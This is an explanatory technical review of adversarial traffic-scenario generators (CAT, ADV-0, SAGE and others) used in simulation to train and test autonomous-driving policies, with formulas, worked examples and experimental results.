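CAT takes its candidate paths from DenseTNT, a pretrained predictor that estimates a probability for each of many possible endpoints. *DenseTNT* (2021) describes the version built for a Waymo competition, which selects endpoints by repeatedly taking the most probable one and removing its close neighbours. A small network then fills in the path to each selected endpoint. Zhang and colleagues use 32 candidates and give each one the probability of its endpoint.

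For the ego vehicle, CAT uses up to five of its most recent trajectories in the same scene. The score of candidate i is

score(Aᵢ) = pᵢ · Σⱼ qⱼ · cᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is the candidate's prior probability and qⱼ is the probability of ego trajectory j under the driving policy. The collision factor cᵢⱼ is 0.99ᵏ if the vehicles' outlines first overlap at step k, and zero if they never do. With ten steps a second, a crash after 1 second has a factor of 0.90 and a crash after 8 seconds 0.45, because forecasts become less reliable with time. CAT selects the candidate with the highest score.

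This score simplifies the formula above. The probabilities qⱼ come from earlier runs and are the same for every candidate, so CAT does not predict how the ego vehicle would respond to a particular attack.

Suppose all four continuations in the first section's four-trajectory example are on the list, and the tight cut-in and the swerve both hit the ego vehicle at the same step. The cut-in's score is 99 times the swerve's, so CAT selects the cut-in. But if only the swerve causes a crash, CAT selects the swerve, because the other scores are zero. Multiplying by the prior favors more probable attacks among those that work, but it sets no minimum probability.

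A normal merge can also score higher than the cut-in, even though the cut-in causes a crash every time. If the five ego trajectories have equal weight and one of them collides with the merging vehicle, the merge scores 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.018 before the time discount, compared with 0.0099 for the cut-in.

### CAT's attacks and training results

Zhang and colleagues compared the two systems on 100 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, using three kinds of ego vehicle. The figures for CAT are based on five recorded ego trajectories.

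| Traffic | Replayed ego vehicle | Intelligent Driver Model | Trained policy | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 0% | 34% | 14% | – |
| STRIVE | 85% | 82% | 66% | 153 s |
| CAT | 91% | 86% | 69% | 3.3 s |

The percentages are the shares of scenes that ended in a crash. CAT's lead of three to six percentage points is small for 100 scenes, and its main advantage is speed. Generating a million attacks one after another would take nearly five years with STRIVE and about 39 days with CAT.

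In the training experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 400 scenes to train the policy and another 100 to test it. In each training episode, CAT picked a scene, selected an attack against the ego vehicle's latest trajectories and replayed it while the policy drove. The policy learned from the result, and CAT stored the new ego trajectory for its next attack on that scene. The researchers compared this closed loop with three alternatives.

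| Traffic used in training | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, CAT traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| CAT attacks, generated once in advance | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| CAT attacks, updated during training | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

Updating the attacks helped, and the policy made almost as much progress as one trained without attacks. The rule-based attacks, which bent the adversary's path into the ego vehicle's route, also reduced crashes but left the policy overcautious. This supports the view that training needs believable adversaries, though the two kinds of attack may also have differed in severity. The best policy still crashed in more than one in eight recorded scenes, so the training improved a weak driver without making it safe.

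The crash rates in CAT traffic also partly measure familiarity with CAT. In a later experiment in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025), training with CAT instead of recorded traffic reduced the collision rate in CAT scenarios from 45.4% to 29.8%. In scenarios with rule-based attacks, the rate fell less than half as much, from 46.1% to 38.9%.

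### What 32 candidates can miss

Suppose that a tester draws 32 trajectories independently from the four-trajectory prior. The chance that a behaviour appears at least once is

tight cut-in: 1 − (1 − 0.0099)³² ≈ 27%

near-impossible swerve: 1 − (1 − 0.0001)³² ≈ 0.3%

The prior excludes nearly all of the absurd attacks, but it also leaves the useful one out of the candidates in 73% of searches. In most of those searches no candidate causes a crash, so every score is zero and the selection rule can't rank them. In about 0.23% of searches, the candidates include the swerve but not the cut-in, so the swerve is selected. Over a million training episodes, that would amount to about 2,300 absurd attacks.

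Drawing more candidates makes both behaviours more common. With 300 draws, the cut-in appears in 95% of searches and the swerve in 3%.

DenseTNT's candidates are not independent draws, so these percentages do not apply exactly to CAT. Removing close neighbours allows more unusual endpoints onto the list, and if there were only four possible behaviours, the list would include all of them. But a real road has many more than 32 possible endpoints, and a manoeuvre that ranks below the cut-off is left out every time CAT searches the same scene. Repeating the search would therefore not find it, although repeated random draws could.

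*CtRL-Sim* (2024), which presents a different traffic model, offers some evidence of how often CAT fails to find a collision. It used CAT to generate 3,577 scenarios in which the ego vehicle followed its recorded path, so CAT could target that exact path. Only about 60% contained a collision between the two vehicles. Any colliding candidate would have scored above zero, so the other 40% presumably had no such candidates, although in some of those scenes no plausible attack may have existed.

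STRIVE's search can move a latent vector step by step into unlikely regions, so it does not depend on random draws. But its decoder can only produce what it has learned. Rempe and colleagues report that STRIVE had difficulty making a parked car pull out in front of the ego vehicle, a realistic danger that was rare in the training data.

### Later criticism

Nie and colleagues object that CAT can produce vehicles that spin in place or make kinematically impossible turns to intercept the ego vehicle. Such errors are possible because a candidate's probability depends on its endpoint, so an unrealistic path to an ordinary endpoint can still receive a high probability. CAT also has no equivalent of STRIVE's bicycle model to correct the path.

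Nie and colleagues measured the problem with a realism penalty, a score that is higher for less natural trajectories. Against a replayed ego vehicle, CAT's penalty for unnatural manoeuvres was 8.94, compared with 2.80 for simple rule-based attacks. CAT did better at staying within physical limits such as acceleration, with a penalty of 3.14, compared with 5.61 for the rule-based attacks.

These figures may be unfair to CAT as Zhang and colleagues describe it. Nie and colleagues give its selection rule as the highest collision probability, without the prior factor, and say this follows the original implementation. If so, their results show how CAT performs when the prior supplies the candidates but does not help choose among them.

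*SEAL* (2024) criticises CAT for using a measure of danger that leaves out attacks that force the ego vehicle to brake hard or swerve, and for generating adversaries that often drive straight at the ego vehicle without trying to avoid a crash. A real driver who misjudged a gap would usually brake or steer away at the last moment.

Zhang and colleagues found STRIVE's several loss terms cumbersome to balance, and Rempe and colleagues acknowledge that its adversaries sometimes cross areas where cars cannot drive. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, fault both STRIVE and CAT for limited variety, excessive aggression and trajectories that violate the map. They blame simple objectives, such as minimising distance, that ignore the context of the scene. Methods that alter an existing car's path also depend on where that car starts.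 If it is too far from the ego vehicle, the attack either fails or becomes unrealistically aggressive. Kim and Choi instead place a new car in contact with the ego vehicle and reconstruct its path backwards from that point.

Researchers still use STRIVE and CAT. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) uses STRIVE to create dangerous trajectories for 158 nuScenes scenes, and *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) adapts both methods as baselines for a newer system.

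CAT's predictor also stays the same throughout training, as *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* points out. CAT can switch to a different candidate as the ego vehicle's policy improves, but once the policy can handle every candidate in a scene, CAT cannot produce a harder attack for that scene.

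## ADV-0: retraining the adversary towards less likely behaviour

CAT draws its candidates from a fixed traffic model, so some dangerous manoeuvres never appear among them. *ADV-0* (Nie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) retrains the traffic model while the ego vehicle's policy learns, so that harmful manoeuvres become more probable and start to appear among the candidates. ADV-0 starts with CAT's predictor, DenseTNT, and also considers 32 candidates per scene, so the two systems are fairly easy to compare.

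In their earlier paper on SAGE, Nie and colleagues described many attack generators as ways of turning a prior learned from ordinary driving into an adversarial posterior. ADV-0 defines that posterior with an explicit formula and trains the traffic model towards it.

### A zero-sum game

ADV-0 treats training as a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

max over θ, min over ψ: J(θ, ψ)

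Here θ stands for the parameters of the ego vehicle's driving policy, ψ for those of the traffic model that generates the adversary's trajectory, and J for the ego vehicle's expected return. The ego vehicle earns one point per metre of progress along its route, plus a small bonus for speed. It gains 10 points for reaching its destination and loses 10 for colliding or leaving the road. Any of these three events ends the episode.

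This objective is broader than CAT's, which counts only collisions. An adversary can lower the ego vehicle's return without a collision by leaving it stuck at an intersection, and Nie and colleagues show examples of this.

ADV-0 trains the driving policy and the traffic model in turn. It uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to improve the policy against the attacks while the traffic model stays fixed, then holds the policy fixed and updates the traffic model. Nie and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this process converges to a Nash equilibrium, where neither the policy nor the traffic model can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The proof assumes exact optimisation at every step, but the working system uses approximations. In a stability test, none of five runs diverged over 2 million simulation steps, twice the normal length of training.

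### The most harmful distribution near the prior

Without a restriction, the best adversary would always choose the single most harmful trajectory, however absurd. Nie and colleagues therefore look for a distribution Q that makes failure likely but stays close to the prior P. They define failure as a return J(Y) at or below a threshold ε:

maximise the log-probability of J(Y) ≤ ε under Q, subject to KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ δ

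A threshold is hard to optimise, because a trajectory that almost causes a failure counts for no more than a harmless one. Nie and colleagues replace it with the return itself. They also replace the fixed limit δ with a penalty of τ for each unit of divergence:

maximise E_Q[−J(Y)] − τ · KL(Q ‖ P)

This problem has an exact solution:

Q*(Y|X) = P(Y|X) · exp(−J(Y)/τ) / Z(X)

The constant Z(X) is the sum of P(Y|X) · exp(−J(Y)/τ) over all trajectories, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals −τ · KL(Q ‖ Q*) + τ log Z(X). The second term does not depend on Q, and the KL divergence is zero when Q equals Q* and positive otherwise, so Q* maximizes the objective.

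The formula multiplies each prior probability by a factor that grows as the ego vehicle's return falls, so a trajectory with zero prior probability stays at zero. τ is the temperature. If one trajectory's return is τ points lower than another's, its factor is e (about 2.7) times as large.

### How temperature changes the four-trajectory example

Suppose the ego vehicle's return is 50 when the neighbouring car stays in its lane, 45 when it merges normally, 20 after a tight cut-in and 15 after a swerve. The formula gives these distributions:

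| What the neighbouring car does | Return | Prior | τ = 5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 50 | 90% | 17% | under 0.001% |
| Merges normally | 45 | 9% | 5% | under 0.001% |
| Cuts in tightly | 20 | 0.99% | 76% | 40% |
| Swerves across at an almost impossible angle | 15 | 0.01% | 2% | 60% |

At τ = 5, the adversary is close to what a tester would want. The tight cut-in appears in about 75% of draws instead of 1%, while the swerve is still rare. At τ = 1, the swerve becomes the most common behaviour.

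The prior makes the cut-in 99 times as probable as the swerve, but the swerve's return is 5 points lower, which multiplies its relative weight by exp(5/τ). When τ falls below about 1.09, this factor exceeds 99 and the swerve becomes more probable than the cut-in. If both crashes had the same return, the cut-in would stay 99 times as probable at every temperature. A low temperature can therefore favour absurd manoeuvres that are only slightly more harmful than realistic ones. Absurd manoeuvres often are more harmful, because they leave the ego vehicle less time to react.

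Mean log-likelihood under the prior falls from −0.36 for the prior itself to −3.8 at τ = 5 and −7.4 at τ = 1, while the variance rises from 0.6 to 3.5 and then to 5.1. These changes show that the adversary has moved into rarer behaviour, but they do not distinguish an adversary that has mostly found cut-ins from one that has mostly found swerves.

### Scoring 32 candidates against five stored trajectories

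With four trajectories, Q* is simple enough to calculate by hand. On a real road, Z(X) covers every possible trajectory, and finding each one's return would require a separate simulation. ADV-0 therefore uses 32 candidates from the current traffic model and estimates their returns without running the simulator.

Like CAT, ADV-0 stores the ego vehicle's five most recent trajectories in each scene. If it has none, it first runs the policy once against recorded traffic. A simple geometric calculation, called the proxy, overlays each candidate on each stored trajectory. The proxy adds up the ego vehicle's progress until the two vehicles' outlines overlap or the ego vehicle leaves its route or reaches its destination, then applies the corresponding penalty or bonus. The estimated return is the average over the stored trajectories.

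Suppose each of the five stored trajectories earns 40 points for progress and 10 for arriving. A candidate that hits none of them has an estimated return of 50. A candidate that hits one halfway along reduces that trajectory's score to 20 − 10 = 10, so the average is (10 + 4 × 50)/5 = 42. If it hits all five halfway along, the average is 10.

The stored trajectories are fixed, so a candidate can change the estimate only by colliding with one of them. This makes the proxy closer to CAT's score than one would expect from the broader objective. The main differences are that ADV-0 counts the progress lost after a crash and leaves out the candidate's prior probability.

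Nie and colleagues checked the proxy by simulating 12,800 candidates against policies at four stages of training. When two candidates' true returns differed by more than 5 points, the proxy ranked them correctly 80% of the time. It ranked the most harmful of the 32 candidates first in 61% of cases and in the top four in 84%.

When the ego vehicle could react in the same test, attacks chosen by the proxy caused a crash in 51% of episodes and another kind of failure in 21%. Attacks chosen by a score based only on collisions caused crashes in 57% of episodes but other failures in only 8%. The formula does not directly reward these other failures, so they presumably occur when the ego vehicle avoids a predicted crash by stopping or leaving its route.

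### Selecting an attack

ADV-0 chooses candidate k with the probability

exp(−Ĵₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−Ĵⱼ/τ)

where Ĵₖ is the candidate's estimated return. This function is called a softmax. As τ approaches zero, it always selects the candidate with the lowest estimated return, and a very high τ makes all 32 almost equally likely. As in CAT, the chosen trajectory then plays back unchanged.

This formula omits the prior probability P(Y|X). The omission would be correct if the 32 candidates were independent draws, because probable trajectories would appear on the list more often. But DenseTNT removes close neighbours, so a common manoeuvre may appear only once. If the list held each of the four example trajectories once, the softmax at τ = 5 would choose the swerve 73% of the time and the cut-in 27%, compared with 2% and 76% under the ideal formula. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this step resamples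 a finite set and does not sample exactly from Q*. The prior still limits the attacks, but mainly by determining which trajectories are on the list.

### Learning from pairs

ADV-0 also uses the proxy's estimated returns to retrain the traffic model. The technique is adapted from direct preference optimisation, which developers use to train language models on human preferences. For each scene, ADV-0 forms up to eight pairs of candidate trajectories and labels the trajectory in each pair with the lower estimated return as preferred. The two returns must differ by more than 5 points and the trajectories must lie more than 2 metres apart, so that the preferences do not merely reflect small errors in the proxy or trivial differences in path.

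Pairs solve the problem of the unknown constant Z. Rearranging the formula for the ideal adversary gives

−J(Y) = τ · log [Q*(Y|X) / P(Y|X)] + τ · log Z(X)

The last term is the same for every trajectory in a scene. If w is the preferred trajectory and l the other, subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

J(l) − J(w) = τ · (log [Q*(w|X) / P(w|X)] − log [Q*(l|X) / P(l|X)])

In the example at τ = 5, the ideal adversary makes the swerve 209 times and the cut-in 77 times as probable as under the prior. The logarithms of these ratios, 5.34 and 4.34, differ by 1. Multiplying that difference by τ gives 5, which is the difference between the returns of 20 and 15. The calculation does not require Z, which is about 0.00024 here.

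A standard model of preferences gives w a probability of σ(J(l) − J(w)) of winning the comparison, where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Replacing the ideal adversary Q* with the trainable traffic model G gives the loss for one pair:

−log σ(τ · (log [G(w|X) / P(w|X)] − log [G(l|X) / P(l|X)]))

Training reduces this loss by making w more probable relative to l than it was under the original prior, which stays frozen for comparison. After several updates, manoeuvres like w can move up the ranking, and similar trajectories can join the list of candidates.

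ADV-0 repeats this after every five updates of the driving policy, using new candidates and the latest stored ego trajectories. If the ego vehicle has learned to brake for the tight cut-in, the estimated return for that attack rises, so the next pairs can favour a different attack.

The loss restrains the traffic model less than its KL penalty would lead one to expect. Nie and colleagues' proof that the loss recovers Q* assumes that preferences follow the probabilities above, so the less harmful trajectory is sometimes preferred. ADV-0 always labels the trajectory with the lower estimated return as preferred, so the loss keeps falling however far apart the two trajectories' probabilities move. The loss also uses a very low temperature, 0.05. If the returns are not rescaled, the ideal adversary at that temperature would multiply a trajectory's relative weight by e¹⁰⁰ for a 5-point difference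 in return, which would overwhelm almost any difference in prior probability. A low learning rate and a limited number of updates probably do more than the penalty to keep the model close to ordinary driving.

### The measured shift in likelihood

Nie and colleagues compared the log-likelihoods of trajectories from ADV-0, CAT and the original predictor. ADV-0's log-likelihoods were lower and more widely spread. They also fell during training, which is consistent with the adversary moving on to rarer attacks as the ego vehicle learned to handle common ones.

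The direction is the same as in the four-trajectory example, but it would be the same at either temperature. Nie and colleagues describe the new attacks as rare but plausible. The likelihoods are evidence only that the attacks are rare. For plausibility, Nie and colleagues rely on a separate realism penalty, which they report as comparable to that of other methods.

### Coverage compared with a fixed prior

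A fairer test of retraining changes only the traffic model. Nie and colleagues ran one by comparing ADV-0 with the original predictor, selecting candidates by estimated return in both cases.

| Traffic model | Critical time to collision | Rare cluster | Ego vehicle collides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original predictor | 54% | 14% | 36.3% |
| Retrained by ADV-0 | 69% | 25% | 40.7% |

In their test recordings, Nie and colleagues treat a time to collision below 0.4 seconds as critical. They sort trajectories into ten clusters by speed, curvature and distance travelled, and count the two sparsest as rare.

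Retraining raised the share of attacks in rare clusters by 11 percentage points but the collision rate by only 4.4, so it changed the kind of attack more than the success rate. The rare-cluster share is a crude measure of coverage because it could rise whether the adversary found many new manoeuvres or repeated one unusual manoeuvre in many scenes. An impossible swerve could also fall into a sparse cluster and be counted as rare.

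### Comparison with CAT and SAGE

Nie and colleagues tested several attack generators against three kinds of ego vehicle. The percentages show how often the ego vehicle collided with the adversary.

| Traffic | Replayed ego vehicle | Intelligent Driver Model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | – | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| SAGE | 74.5% | 36.5% | 35.4% |
| CAT | 90.1% | 43.1% | 36.8% |
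| ADV-0 | 91.1% | 45.8% | 40.7% |
| Rule-based attacks | 100% | 74.7% | 69.6% |

ADV-0 caused slightly more collisions than CAT and clearly more than SAGE, which also aims for realism. The simple rule-based attacks caused far more collisions than any of the three, so ranking methods by collision rate alone would favour those least based on how people drive.

CAT's rates against the two reactive ego vehicles are about half those Zhang and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that the attacks in this comparison targeted a single earlier ego trajectory, while they used five.

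Most of ADV-0's success against the trained policy comes from how it selects candidates. When Nie and colleagues selected among the original predictor's candidates by the predictor's own probabilities, the policy collided in 12.5% of episodes. Selecting by estimated return raised this to 36.3%, about the same as CAT, and retraining added the remaining 4.4 points. Against the Intelligent Driver Model, selecting by return without retraining reached 40.1% and was less effective than CAT.

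### The temperature study

Nie and colleagues also trained driving policies at different selection temperatures and got the best results at τ = 0.1. Performance was worse when τ was near zero, probably because the strongest attacks overwhelmed the policy early in training. At τ = 5, selection was so close to random that the adversary no longer exposed weaknesses reliably.

These values do not carry over to the four-trajectory example, where τ = 5 worked well and 30 points separated the tight cut-in from staying in lane. If one of 32 candidates instead has an estimated return 10 points lower than the others, its weight at τ = 5 is e², or 7.4, times theirs, and ADV-0 selects it only 19% of the time.

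At τ = 0.1, a one-point difference multiplies the weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Unless ADV-0 rescales the returns first, it almost always chooses the most harmful candidate, and chance matters only when several candidates have nearly equal scores. Such ties may be common, because candidates that miss every stored trajectory all receive the same estimate. The best setting in the experiment was therefore much closer to worst-case selection than to the mild reweighting in the example.

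### Effects on trained policies

To find out whether these attacks produce better driving policies, Nie and colleagues trained policies on 400 Waymo scenes and tested them on 100 others. They used six reinforcement learning algorithms with five runs each, and the table averages the results.

| Traffic used in training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, CAT attacks | Crashes, SAGE attacks | Crashes, rule-based attacks | Route completed, recorded traffic |
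|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 20.9% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% | 69.2% |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1% | 31.1% | 31.4% | 27.9% | 68.2% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 72.0% |
| ADV-0 without retraining | 16.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 71.9% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% | 74.2% |

None of the policies had trained against SAGE attacks, so the SAGE column shows how well they handle unfamiliar attacks. Policies trained with ADV-0 crashed less often under these attacks than those trained with CAT, which suggests they learned more than how to counter ADV-0's own attacks. They also completed more of their routes in recorded traffic, which is evidence that they had not become overcautious.

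Retraining the traffic model accounts for only part of the improvement. In recorded traffic and against SAGE, selection by estimated return produced most of the gain over CAT. Retraining reduced crashes by less than one additional percentage point, well below the typical variation of about 2 points between runs. It helped more against CAT and rule-based attacks, where it reduced crashes by 2.8 and 2.2 points.

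The averages also don't show differences between algorithms. With TD3, retraining lowered the average crash rate over five kinds of traffic from 31.4% to 25.5%, but raised the crash rate in recorded traffic from 16.0% to 18.7%.

The experiments with TD3 also gave the clearest evidence that the adversary needs to keep changing. Nie and colleagues retrained one traffic model only at the start, using pairs labelled against the initial policy. Policies trained with this fixed adversary had an average crash rate of 37.8%, higher than with an adversary that was never retrained and higher than the 34.4% for training on recorded traffic alone. Retraining therefore helped only when the labels were updated to reflect the policy's current weaknesses.

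Small improvements in the proxy seem to matter less. In a separate comparison, replacing the proxy with returns from full simulation lowered the crash rate only from 24.0% to 23.7%, while a cruder proxy that recorded only collisions raised it to 27.0%.

The full system took 5.9 hours for a million training steps on two graphics processors, compared with 4.0 hours for CAT. ADV-0 also works with planners, which output a future path instead of steering and braking commands. Fine-tuning with ADV-0 reduced the crash rate from 35.7% to 26.3% for PlanTF, a planner that scores several possible trajectories, and from 39.6% to 30.5% for SMART, the traffic model discussed earlier, used here as a planner. The fine-tuned planners deviated slightly more from their target speed. Nie and colleagues did not report results for the same fine-tuning with ordinary traffic, so some of the improvement may come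 from the extra training itself.

### Tests on dangerous recordings

Generated attacks may share unrealistic features, so Nie and colleagues also looked for dangerous situations in Waymo recordings that the policies had not seen. From 500 additional segments, they selected four groups:

- scenes with a time to collision below 0.4 seconds
- scenes in which two road users passed through the same spot less than a second apart
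- scenes with hard braking or abrupt changes in acceleration
- scenes with trajectories from the two sparsest clusters

They placed each trained policy in these scenes with either replayed or reactive traffic, and the results below are for reactive traffic. A near miss is a time to collision below 1 second or a gap below half a metre, without a crash. The second column gives the share of time when the ego vehicle would have needed to brake harder than 6 m/s² to avoid a collision.

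| Traffic used in training | Near misses | Time needing hard braking | Average shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 89.5% | 69.7% | 0.59 s |
| Rule-based attacks | 74.5% | 48.8% | 0.86 s |
| CAT | 83.0% | 44.8% | 0.83 s |
| ADV-0 | 63.5% | 33.7% | 0.99 s |

With replayed traffic, ADV-0 again had the lowest near-miss rate, 61.0% against 75.4% for CAT, and spent the least time in situations that required hard braking. This is the strongest evidence that its training transfers to real dangerous situations, because no attack generator was used to create the scenes.

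That evidence has two weaknesses. First, the groups may be small. They make up 7.4%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 5.2% of the scenes, or only 37, 17, 16 and 26 scenes if those are shares of the 500 segments. Second, the results omit the crash rate. Near misses exclude crashes by definition, so a policy could have fewer near misses because it crashed more often. The longer time to collision and reduced need for hard braking make this less likely, but do not rule it out.

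### Attacks that no driver could avoid

A crash that no driver could avoid gives the ego vehicle a very low return, so ADV-0's labels tend to favour such crashes. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, argue that these attacks weaken training. If the ego vehicle crashes whatever it does, the return cannot be used to tell which action was better, and the policy may become overcautious. They add that plausibility does not solve the problem, because an adversary can behave as a real driver might and still make a crash unavoidable.

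Their system, AlignADV, uses the same kind of preference learning with different labels. A rule-based expert driver attempts the generated scenarios, and the training pairs favour dangerous scenarios that the expert can survive. According to Mei and colleagues, this reduced the number of unsolvable scenarios from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000. The average time to collision fell only from 0.582 to 0.577 seconds, so the attacks remained about as dangerous by that measure.

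Replacing ordinary adversarial scenarios with solvable ones reduced the trained policies' crash rate in recorded traffic only slightly, from 15.95% to 14.79%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A small effect is unsurprising because only about 4% of the original scenarios were unsolvable. The crash rate fell further, to 11.80%, when AlignADV also predicted which scenarios the current policy would fail and used those more often in training.

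## SAGE and guided diffusion: choosing between danger and realism

ADV-0 largely fixes the balance between danger and realism while training the traffic model. Nie and colleagues' earlier system, SAGE, lets the user choose that balance after training, with a setting that ranges from ordinary driving to aggressive attacks. Guided diffusion systems offer a similar choice by steering a traffic model as it generates each trajectory.

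### The Pareto front

A tester can sometimes make a scenario both more dangerous and more realistic, for instance by replacing a clumsy attack with a well-judged one. The Pareto front is the set of scenarios that cannot be improved in this way, so making one of them more dangerous makes it less realistic. The scores below are invented.

| What the neighbouring car does | Danger | Realism penalty | On the front |
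|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Merges normally | 1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Cuts in tightly | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| Weaves, then cuts in | 7 | 3 | No |
| Swerves across at an almost impossible angle | 9 | 6 | Yes |

The plain cut-in is both more dangerous and more realistic than the weaving car, which keeps the weaving car off the Pareto front. The swerve is on the front because no other scenario is as dangerous, so a scenario can be on the front without being plausible.

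The usual way to pick a point is to maximise a weighted sum, w × danger − (1 − w) × penalty. With these scores, staying in lane has the highest sum when w is below 0.11, the tight cut-in when w is between 0.11 and 0.83, and the swerve when w is above 0.83. The normal merge is on the front but never has the highest sum, because a weighted sum skips points that lie in a dent between their neighbours. Nie and colleagues also object that a model trained with one set of weights gives only one point on the front, and that changing the balance usually requires retraining, which takes a lot of compute.

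### SAGE's two rules

SAGE fine-tunes DenseTNT, the predictor that CAT also uses. For each scene it draws 32 trajectories and checks whether the adversary's outline crosses the edge of the road or hits a background vehicle. Nie and colleagues argue that a path through a building is invalid, not merely less desirable, so no amount of danger should compensate for it. They form training pairs by two rules:

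- A trajectory that passes the check beats any trajectory that fails it.
- Between two trajectories that pass, the one with the higher weighted sum of danger and realism wins, provided the scores differ by more than 0.2.

The loss for each pair has the same form as ADV-0's. The danger score for a crash is 10 × (1 − t/T), where t is the time of the crash and T is the length of the scenario, so a crash a quarter of the way through scores 7.5. A near miss scores at most 1, and about 0.37 if the vehicles' centres are 5 metres apart at their closest. The weighted sum also subtracts the realism penalty that Nie and colleagues used to assess CAT.

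Removing the map check lowered the collision rate against a replayed ego vehicle from 76.2% to 66.4% and raised the penalty for crossing lines from 1.08 to 11.65. Keeping the adversary on the road therefore did not make the scenarios less dangerous. An ordinary weighted penalty for map violations did nearly as well as the strict rule, with a collision rate of 78.1% and a line-crossing penalty of 1.49. The strict rule also works only as a strong preference, since about one in ten trajectories still violated the map during training.

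### Interpolating between two models

Nie and colleagues train two copies of the predictor. One gives danger a weight of 0.9 and realism 0.1, and the other reverses the weights. To generate scenarios, SAGE averages the two networks parameter by parameter:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ_real + λ · θ_adv

Here θ_real and θ_adv are the parameters of the realistic and adversarial models, and λ ranges from 0 to 1. The averaged network generates candidates, and SAGE selects the one with the highest score, weighted by the user's preferred balance between realism and danger.

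Averaging the parameters of two arbitrary neural networks usually produces one that performs badly. It can work here because both copies start from the same trained predictor and stay close to it. Earlier research on other networks found that every weighted average of two such copies often performs well, a property called linear mode connectivity.

A simplified case shows why the averages can even be optimal. Suppose that danger is greatest at one set of parameters, θ_A, that realism is greatest at another, θ_R, and that both fall with the square of the distance from their peaks, at the same rate. For a user who gives danger a weight of μ, the best parameters are then

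μ · θ_A + (1 − μ) · θ_R

The best models for each balance μ all lie on one straight line. SAGE's two copies are on that line at μ = 0.1 and μ = 0.9, so a weighted average of them can exactly match the best model for any balance in between. For example, a user who wants μ = 0.3 sets λ to 0.25. Outside that range, the nearer copy is the best available, and the loss grows with the square of the distance from the range. More specialised copies cover a wider range, although Nie and colleagues state the reverse in their discussion of the formula.

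Real networks do not have such regular rewards. For a more general case, Nie and colleagues prove only that the loss is at most a multiple of the squared distance between the two copies. In their experiments, which are more persuasive, averaging parameters gave more realistic attacks at a given level of danger than averaging the two models' trajectories. This is unsurprising, since averaging a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right gives a path that runs into it.

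Interpolation also performed almost as well as separate training. The averaged model at the midpoint caused collisions in 50.4% of scenes, with a penalty of 0.48 for unnatural manoeuvres. A model trained separately for a fixed balance caused collisions in 50.7%, with a penalty of 0.44.

### Collisions and realism along the range

Nie and colleagues tested three settings against four kinds of ego vehicle. The rule-based expert knows the exact positions of all vehicles and slows down when it predicts a crash. The last column gives the penalty for unnatural manoeuvres in tests against the replayed ego vehicle.

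| Attack | Replayed | Intelligent Driver Model | Trained policy | Rule-based expert | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, danger weight 0 | 16.3% | 13.9% | 11.2% | 4.9% | 0.33 |
| SAGE, danger weight 0.5 | 50.4% | 21.0% | 13.7% | 11.1% | 0.48 |
| SAGE, danger weight 1 | 76.2% | 33.5% | 28.4% | 19.8% | 1.43 |
| CAT | 94.9% | 43.5% | 30.3% | 18.2% | 8.94 |

Against a replayed ego vehicle, the first half of the range raises the collision rate by 34 percentage points and the realism penalty by 0.15, while the second half raises them by 26 percentage points and 0.95. Against the trained policy, the first half adds only 2.5 percentage points of collisions, and each extra collision reduces realism by about the same amount throughout the range. An ego vehicle that can brake or steer away avoids the mild attacks, so a front measured against replay understates how much realism is lost in causing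 collisions.

SAGE's advantage over CAT in realism is partly due to overlap between its training and the test. Nie and colleagues trained SAGE to reduce the same penalty they use to compare the systems, and they fine-tuned it on the same 370 Waymo scenes in which they ran the comparison.

SAGE does less well on a measure it was not trained on, which is how closely the distributions of speed and acceleration in the generated scenarios match those in the recordings. On both, SAGE's most aggressive attacks were further from the recordings than CAT's. Nie and colleagues interpret this as SAGE finding coherent but rare behaviour. However, rare attacks cannot explain why the gap in speed was widest at a danger weight of 0, where the adversary is least aggressive (9.31, compared with 8.09 at a weight of 1 and 7.23 for CAT).

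### Driving policies trained with SAGE

During training, Nie and colleagues gradually raised the danger weight from 0.5 to 1. They also raised the share of episodes with an adversary from 10% to 90% by the halfway point, so that the policy would learn ordinary driving first. They trained on 300 scenes and tested on 70 others.

| Traffic used in training | Crashes, SAGE attacks | Crashes, CAT attacks | Crashes, rule-based attacks | Crashes, recorded traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic |
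|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 44% | 45.4% | 46.1% | 23% | 72% |
| Rule-based attacks | 33% | 34.8% | 29.3% | 13% | 63% |
| CAT | 37% | 29.8% | 38.9% | 18% | 67% |
| SAGE | 31% | 30.7% | 33.4% | 16% | 77% |

Each policy did best against the kind of attack it had trained on, and the SAGE policy came second against the other two kinds. The SAGE policy's clearest advantage is its progress along the route. The policy trained on rule-based attacks crashed least in recorded traffic, but it averaged 6.0 metres per second, compared with 9.3 for the SAGE policy, and completed much less of its route. With 70 test scenes, a difference of two or three percentage points in crash rate is about two scenes.

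Nie and colleagues credit the gradual schedule for the SAGE policy's good performance in ordinary traffic. They do not report training a policy on SAGE's attacks without that schedule, so it is unclear how much of the performance comes from more realistic attacks and how much from introducing them slowly.

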